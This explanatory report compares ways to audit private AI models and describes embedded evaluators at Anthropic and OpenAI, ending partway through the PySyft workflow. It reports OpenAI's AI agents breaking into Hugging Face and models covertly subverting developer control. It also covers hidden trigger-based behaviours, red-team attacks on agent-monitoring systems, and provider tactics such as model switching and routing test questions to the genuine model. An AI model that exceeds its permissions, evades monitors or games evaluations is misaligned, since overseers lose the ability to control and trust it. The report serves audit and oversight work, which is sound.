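# Auditing a model that stays private: zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation, enclaves, remote execution and vetted access compared

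## What a confidential audit has to hide and what it has to prove

An audit of an AI model is confidential when the model's owner, a company or public body, keeps the model private from the outside auditor. The auditor often has secrets too, such as unpublished test questions or records about real people. People who see neither the model nor the test should still have good reason to believe the finding. There are five ways to do this, ranging from contracts with hand-picked inspectors to cryptographic proofs.

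*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one such audit, of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Google held the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its answers.

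Both obvious shortcuts would have given a secret away. If AVERI had sent the questions through the model's ordinary online interface (its API), Google's servers would have received them as plain text. The questions might then have ended up in the training data of a later model, which would score well from memory. Such exposure is common. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 4.7 million test items, from 263 benchmarks, which researchers had leaked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simply by testing them. If Google had instead handed over the weights, it would have given away the product of a very large investment.

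### Secrets, and whom they are kept from

Weights and test questions are the best-known secrets in an audit, but there are others, and each must be hidden from a particular set of people.

| Secret | Who usually holds it | Who must not see it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owner | Auditor, rivals, the company that runs the machines | Anyone with a copy can run the model |
| Architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill) | Owner | Auditor, rivals | Rivals could copy the design |
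| Inference code (the software that turns a question into an answer) | Owner | Auditor, rivals | It may contain trade secrets |
| Test questions | Auditor | Owner | The owner could train on them |
| Audit code and scoring rules | Auditor | Owner, and anyone whom the model scores | People who know the rules can game them |
| User records | Owner, or the users themselves | Auditor | Privacy law, and the users' own interests |

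An audit can protect some of these and not others. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial between the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in which the weights and the questions stayed private, but Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. Some cryptographic systems hide the weights but assume the architecture is public.

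An audit may involve more than two parties. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funding agency that scores applications with a language model. The agency has to hide the scoring rules from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their applications to them. If the agency rents the model, it may also want to hide the rules from the supplier, and the supplier wants to protect the model's weights.

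Sometimes an audit only has to hide which questions the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes that a provider answer a large set of questions without knowing which ones those are. A provider that wants to conceal unfair treatment then has to falsify many more answers, and the auditor has a better chance of noticing.

### Four things to prove

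Secrecy gets in the way of proof, because the usual way to convince a sceptic is to show the evidence. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, uses the word verifiability for the capacity to confirm that a claim about an AI system is true, often by technical means. The result of an audit rests on four such claims:

1. The machine ran the agreed computation.
2. It used the agreed data.
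3. It used the agreed model.
4. Users get that same model.

An invented example shows how they come apart. A lender uses a private model to approve loans, and an auditor holds private records of past applicants. They agree on a common test of fairness, demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of two groups, a and b:

|P(approved | a) − P(approved | b)| ≤ θ

They set the permitted gap θ at 0.05. Both load their secrets into a sealed computer, which calculates that the model approves 60% of group a and 58% of group b. The gap is 0.02, so the lender passes. The next morning the lender deploys a different model, which approves 60% of group a and 45% of group b, a gap of 0.15. The certificate is accurate and nobody has seen a weight or a record they shouldn't have, but the certificate is useless to the lender's customers because the fourth claim is false.

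The other three can also fail unnoticed. The sealed program might print 0.02 regardless of its input. The lender might supply records on which an unfair model happens to look fair, or load a model built only for the audit. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls the use of such records "data forging" and the use of one model for the audit and another for customers "model switching".

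Meta's Llama 4 models provided real cases in April 2025. LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, had ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site said that Meta should have been clearer about the customisation, and it added the publicly released version. People who relied on the original ranking had learned about a different model from the one they could download. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, a practice that breaks the third claim.

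The fourth claim is the hardest to secure, since it concerns what happens after the auditor has finished. Providers have a commercial motive to switch models at that point, because a smaller or compressed model costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The provider can also swap models on a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) studies. If the share is 5%, an auditor who sends 20 prompts has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of receiving answers only from the genuine model.

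*Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that larger audit samples and tighter tolerances reduce the scope for manipulation after the audit but do not eliminate it. Techniques that detect changed weights from the outside may become useful, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that researchers need to understand the techniques' limits more rigorously.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it, which makes a swap detectable. The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file that gives it too. Suppose an owner publishes the hash of its weights on Monday, and on Friday a sealed computer hashes the weights it receives and compares the two strings. If the owner has changed even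 one weight in between, the strings will not match.

A cryptographic commitment must be binding, so that its maker cannot change the secret unnoticed, and hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the secret. Hashing the secret alone can fail to hide it if it is easy to guess. For example, if an auditor commits to a verdict by hashing either "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Attaching a long random number to the secret before hashing it prevents this.

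In a textbook commitment, the maker later reveals the secret so the other side can check it. The owner of a private model never reveals the weights, so the check has to rely on an enclave or a cryptographic proof. Users can also make commitments. In the design of Franzese and colleagues, a company's customers give the auditor commitments to their queries, so the company can no longer rewrite its records before the audit.

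If the owner knows the questions before it commits to a model, it can tune the model to them and commit to the tuned version. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a safer order for tests that a public program generates. The owner commits to the model first, and a public random value drawn afterwards, such as a lottery result, determines the questions. Any number of auditors can then reproduce the same test.

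### Trusted third parties

The simplest way to protect both a private model and private test data is to give them to a third party that both sides trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is that third party for face recognition, under rules that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers submit finished software containing the trained model, and NIST runs it on images that only NIST can access, according to AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*.

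NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its own machines as on the developer's. The software may not contact any server; if it tries, NIST stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may submit a new version only once every four months, which limits how far it can tune its software to the hidden images. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) also required developers to encrypt and sign their submissions. The arrangement works as long as developers trust NIST with their software and the public trusts NIST to report the scores honestly.

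Cryptographers use an imaginary version of such a body as a standard for security. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, describes an honest party that receives everyone's input in private, computes the answer and returns it. A real protocol has no such party, and it counts as secure if an attacker can achieve only what they could also achieve if the imaginary party did the computation.

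### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A protocol's security depends on how its participants may misbehave. Suppose three lenders want to know how many applicants they have rejected in total, without showing each other their own figures. The first has rejected 300. It adds a secret random number, say 70,000, and passes 70,300 to the second lender. The second adds its 500 and passes on 70,800. The third adds its 200 and returns 71,000 to the first, which subtracts the random number and announces the total, 1,000.

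Semi-honest parties follow every step but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. The second lender, on its own, learns nothing from the number 70,300. But if the first and third lenders share their numbers, they can subtract 70,300 from 70,800 to get the second lender's figure. A malicious party departs from the steps. For example, the first lender could announce 5,000 or keep the total to itself. Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient secure-computation systems assume semi-honest behaviour. That is a large assumption in an audit meant to catch an owner that may be cheating, although protocols that withstand malicious parties also exist.

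Neither definition prevents a party from lying about its own input. The third lender could enter 50 instead of 200, just as it could have told that lie to an honest third party. Protection against malicious parties therefore does not stop an owner from entering a model that would look better than the real one. The audit also needs something, such as an earlier commitment, to tie the input to the model being audited.

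### The five methods

In vetted access, the owner lets selected people examine its internal systems or documents under contract, and they report what they find.

In remote execution, the auditor writes code and sends it to the owner. The owner approves the code, runs it on its own servers and sends back only the result. Remote execution and vetted access are both forms of structured access, in which an owner lets chosen outsiders use a system in defined ways without handing it over.

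An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read, and both sides can load their secrets into it. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running.

In secure computation, also called multiparty computation, the parties' computers exchange masked values, much as the three lenders did. They compute the result together without revealing any party's input to the others.

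A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data is true, for example that a committed model reached a certain score. It reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a common standard for comparing these very different methods. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot lets everyone learn the count without learning how anyone else voted. Ordinary oversight tends to reveal more than necessary, as when a doorman checking someone's age also sees the address on their driving licence. An overseer who sees everything could also misuse it.

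The framework breaks the problem into five parts and uses a letter as its example. Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it, as the post can carry a letter in an envelope without reading it. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result cannot work back from it to the secrets behind it. An envelope can't ensure this, so the writer has to leave sensitive details out of the letter. For example, an auditor who obtains the average income of 100 users, and then of 99 of the same users, can calculate the missing user's income. Differential privacy guards against this by adding noise to results, so that no one person's data changes them by more than a set amount.

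Input verification checks that the information going in is what its supplier claims, like the signature on a letter. In an audit, it can confirm that the agreed data and model were used, but it doesn't show that users get the same model unless something outside the test links the audited weights to the live service. Output verification checks that the processing ran as agreed, much as an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with a letter. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same five questions to AI and notes that small organisations could benefit by auditing information they have no right to see.

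Flow governance concerns who can permit the exchange of information or change its rules. For the letter, a safe whose combination only the recipient knows provides this control. In the procedure behind the Gemini audit, code runs only after both sides have approved it. The party that launches the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch the machine off.

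## Vetted auditors inside the company: METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI

Vetted access relies on people more than the other four methods do, because everyone outside the company has to decide whether to believe the auditors' report. The most ambitious examples so far date from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six employees of the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) roughly the same access as its own risk staff. A month later, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

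### Black-box and white-box access

Much of the case for letting auditors inside comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. An auditor with black-box access can only send questions to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also work with the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need background material, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

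Their main concern is failures that ordinary questions are unlikely to trigger. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when a question contains one particular sequence of ten words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 such sequences, so an auditor who tries them at random has almost no chance of finding the right one. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to a question push the model towards the dangerous answer, and search in that direction. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few extra examples. If this brings back an ability that the developer had trained the model to hide, the model had the ability all along and black-box tests missed it.

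Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Thieves can also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its servers, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues had already proposed that auditors either run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights or work on the owner's premises under contracts with legal penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen the second option.

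Before that, outside testing was usually narrower. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of particular abilities and tendencies, including deception and offensive hacking. Such tests can show what a model does under test conditions, but the auditor learns little from them about what is happening in the rest of the company.

### The terms of METR's access at Anthropic

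Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. The six METR employees have company laptops and office space, and they can use internal systems on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, which means making models behave as intended.

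Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. The contracts also bar the rest of METR from seeing the six evaluators' work, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

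METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories it has defined in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

CNA describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.

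### METR's study of AI-accelerated research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest public result of its work inside the company. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the effect is strong, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

The study began before the October arrangement and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The difference matters because the study had a much broader redaction clause, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information.

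METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and saw internal figures on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

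METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, though it calls that share a guess. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

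The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, twelve months of progress equal about 23 months at the earlier pace, which is why METR says Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one.

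The figure depends on how one analyses the data. METR's alternative methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR also had evidence from staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. The numbers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast, unless people overestimate their gains or the work that AI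 speeds up is not what limits progress.

METR was more confident in ruling out a faster increase in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was less sure of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

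### The redactions

Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions but removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of the most consequential findings, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

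The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risk METR had been studying. The argument is reasonable on its own terms, but it also suits a company with competitors, and readers who have seen only the redacted version can't tell how much of the missing text either reason covers.

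METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure has limits because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they ideally should for a question this important.

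A commitment of the kind described earlier could help a little here. METR could publish a hash of its full evidence file with a long random number attached. If Anthropic later agreed to release the file, readers could confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash was published, but they couldn't judge the evidence before the release.

### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private documents. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

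The private report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally correct, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was comfortably below a threshold it might already have crossed.

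Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

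This was METR's second critical review of the same subject in six months. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

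### What a pre-agreed test could have found

Several of the methods in later sections work best, or only, when both sides fix the question in advance. Some of METR's findings could be checked this way. Suppose that Anthropic committed to a file with the date and index score of every model it had trained. An agreed program could publish the ratio between the rates of improvement before and after October 2025 while keeping the individual scores secret. A similar program could use the company's computing records to check whether growth in computing power had sped up.

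The program's result would be only as reliable as the file it ran on. Three of the models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026 and were unreleased, so outsiders would not have known to ask for them. Mowshowitz notes that including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. An owner that wanted a lower number could leave a model out. METR's staff could at least ask the researchers who had trained the models.

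Someone would also have to choose the method of calculation before seeing the data, which would prevent either side from picking the answer it prefers. But METR's alternative calculations ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and a single certified figure of 1.9 would have hidden that spread.

The other findings needed a person. Software can confirm that a committed document contains a certain sentence, but only someone who read both versions of the August report would have noticed that the private one was less confident. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed repeatedly as it learned more, so a test written in August would have been based on its earliest and least informed view. No program could have produced the estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from AI, because that was a judgement drawn from very different kinds of evidence.

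The same goes for security work, where auditors can find vulnerabilities that are not on any list of known weaknesses. In a three-week exercise that METR published in March 2026, one of its staff attacked some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from the research group Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities.

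### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. He made the promise after the revelation that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
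|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring systems is under preliminary agreement | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
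| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. This can teach the model to seek a high score in ways its developers never intended, so METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the company is prepared to share, depending on the project: source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved copies of models from different stages of training, and conversations with the staff responsible. This goes well beyond black-box access, and Goodfire's work on model internals is white-box research in Casper's sense.

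Each agreement covers a particular project, however. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas of study: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI claims that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute this, but to confirm it Apollo would need to search a very large body of records and be sure that none was missing. In the first stage Apollo will receive selected models and relevant data, so its conclusions will depend partly on who selects them.

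*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that govern Apollo's publications. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication, and OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which in computer security usually means time to fix a flaw before it is made public.

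The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, but it also lets the company decide whether its own staff's statements can be published when no document can settle the matter.

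The assessors have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be free to talk to staff at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell an auditor what it has overlooked.

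OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, since METR's team at Anthropic has general access with listed exceptions, whereas the assessors at OpenAI have access only to what is listed. An auditor with only listed access is much less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

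Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise. None of the four had results at the time of the announcements.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of such reports can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. The paper's lead author works at AVERI, which later took part in the Gemini test.

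At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. In January 2026, the paper described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. The paper recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

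Auditors make progressively fewer assumptions at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4, the highest level, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. METR's study illustrates the difficulty. METR could analyse Anthropic's records of training runs in detail, but to be certain that no run was missing, it would need a measurement that Anthropic does not control, such as an independent record of how the company's chips had been used.

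By these definitions, METR's study went beyond AAL-1 in its depth of access and use of interviews. It fell short of a full AAL-2 audit because it covered only one question about the company. OpenAI's pilots are narrower still, though some may examine the models themselves in more depth.

The paper also recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they stop being valid. The three unreleased models in METR's study finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October, so a finding about the company's best model could have been out of date within weeks. Periodic visits cannot keep up with that pace. The paper calls for automated monitoring between visits, and fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

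### Vetted researchers under EU law

Anthropic and OpenAI gave auditors access voluntarily and wrote much of the contract themselves. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act makes vetted access a legal requirement for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can cover a social network's recommendation system, but it was not written for a question like METR's. The national regulator in the country where the platform is established vets applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They can request non-public data that they need to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or to assess the platform's response to those risks. The Act's preamble mentions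 data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of recommendation systems.

The platform cannot choose the researchers or edit their findings. Within 15 days it can ask the regulator to amend a request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. The procedure opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Early enforcement concerned researchers' simpler right, in the same article, to access data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

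### Choosing, paying and staffing the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own auditors, with no regulator involved. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Experts cited by CNA see the companies' power to choose as a threat to auditors' independence. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's February report in May and Anthropic gave it deeper access afterwards. But if a company quietly declined to renew an agreement with a difficult auditor, outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

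Money creates a similar dependence. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a partner. But it accepts free use of the companies' models and could not do this kind of work without their permission. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

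*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so auditors are helping to write their own rules, although the paper proposes a separate, government-backed body to supervise them.

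There are also too few auditors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a company of this kind. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Employee-level access also brings an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up. METR's study partly supports him, since it took more than eleven weeks to answer one question. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods, or a loss of trust in it, would affect what the public knows about two leading developers at once.

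A second set of qualified readers would reduce the dependence on any one auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the public receive a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full one. A regulator with the unredacted version of METR's study could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions and whether Anthropic had good reason to redact it. Anthropic would not have to publish any trade secrets, but the regulator would need staff who can understand the material, and such people are as scarce as the auditors.

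## Questions run on the platform's own servers: the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots

Vetted access depends on the few people a company is willing to let in. With remote execution, auditors instead send a program to run on the company's servers and don't need to be let in themselves. In 2023 outside researchers used this method to study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. A recommendation system chooses which posts or videos each user sees, and it learns from what that user clicked on, liked or ignored.

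### The Christchurch Call and its algorithms initiative

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call. The governments and technology companies that joined promised to work to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, and to find out whether algorithms were leading people towards it.

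Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that a recommendation system learns from people's reactions to items it chose for them. It can therefore reinforce its own predictions and lead users into a narrower and narrower range of content. The group concluded that the best ways to measure this effect were the methods companies already use internally, and it spent a year trying to arrange a pilot.

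Twitter was working with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, on a way for outsiders to reproduce the company's internal research. The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes grew out of that project, according to OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*. New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the initiative in September 2022. It was expected to cost about US$1.5 million and last roughly nine months, according to the announcement as reproduced in AmCham's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022).

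New Zealand contributed NZ$917,000, which Ardern justified in the cabinet paper *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022) by citing the lack of independent research on what social media algorithms show people. OpenMined puts Microsoft's pledge at $500,000. The cabinet paper also names the US government and Twitter as joint funders, but RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) lists only New Zealand and Microsoft. RNZ also noted that Facebook and Google were missing.

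### Twitter's part, and the missing second phase

Twitter was supposed to provide the first test. Its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team planned to give trusted partners secure access to data so they could replicate the company's 2021 paper on algorithmic amplification. Elon Musk took over Twitter within weeks of the announcement. The team was among the first he cut, according to Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)*. The Conversation reported that he also fired Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal, who had spoken for Twitter at the launch.

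Twitter did not formally leave. Paul Ash, who then represented New Zealand's prime minister on the Call, told the NZ Herald that contacts at the company had affirmed its support. Beers and Toner list Twitter among the first-phase collaborators but report no findings from it. OpenMined's accounts of the results cover only Dailymotion and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

Twitter published its recommendation code in 2023. A former executive told Fortune (2023) that publishing the algorithm without the data behind it was "completely dishonest". By contrast, the researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion could analyse data but not the algorithm.

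The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the announcement. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes a global research network as something participants "would like" to build in later phases, but there is still no sign of one. Ash now runs the Christchurch Call Foundation. His October 2026 account of its work, *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, describes a protocol for responding to attacks and a safety benchmark for AI. The foundation has since used that benchmark to test 11 chatbots, as its adviser Mackenzie Rice explains in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. Rice still lists platform design and algorithms among the foundation's programmes.

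### The PySyft workflow

The pilots used PySyft, OpenMined's software library for the programming language Python. Beers and Toner describe how Dailymotion used it, and OpenMined's case study for the UK government adds technical detail. A study goes through six steps:

1. The owner sets up a PySyft server on its own infrastructure and loads the private data. Dailymotion loaded a table that linked each video's ID, title and tags to a measure of how heavily its algorithm recommended the video.
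2. The owner gives the researcher mock data, a table with the same structure as the real one but invented contents.
3. The researcher writes a program, tests it on the mock data and submits it with an explanation of the question.
4. The server alerts the owner, and someone there reads the program and approves or rejects it.
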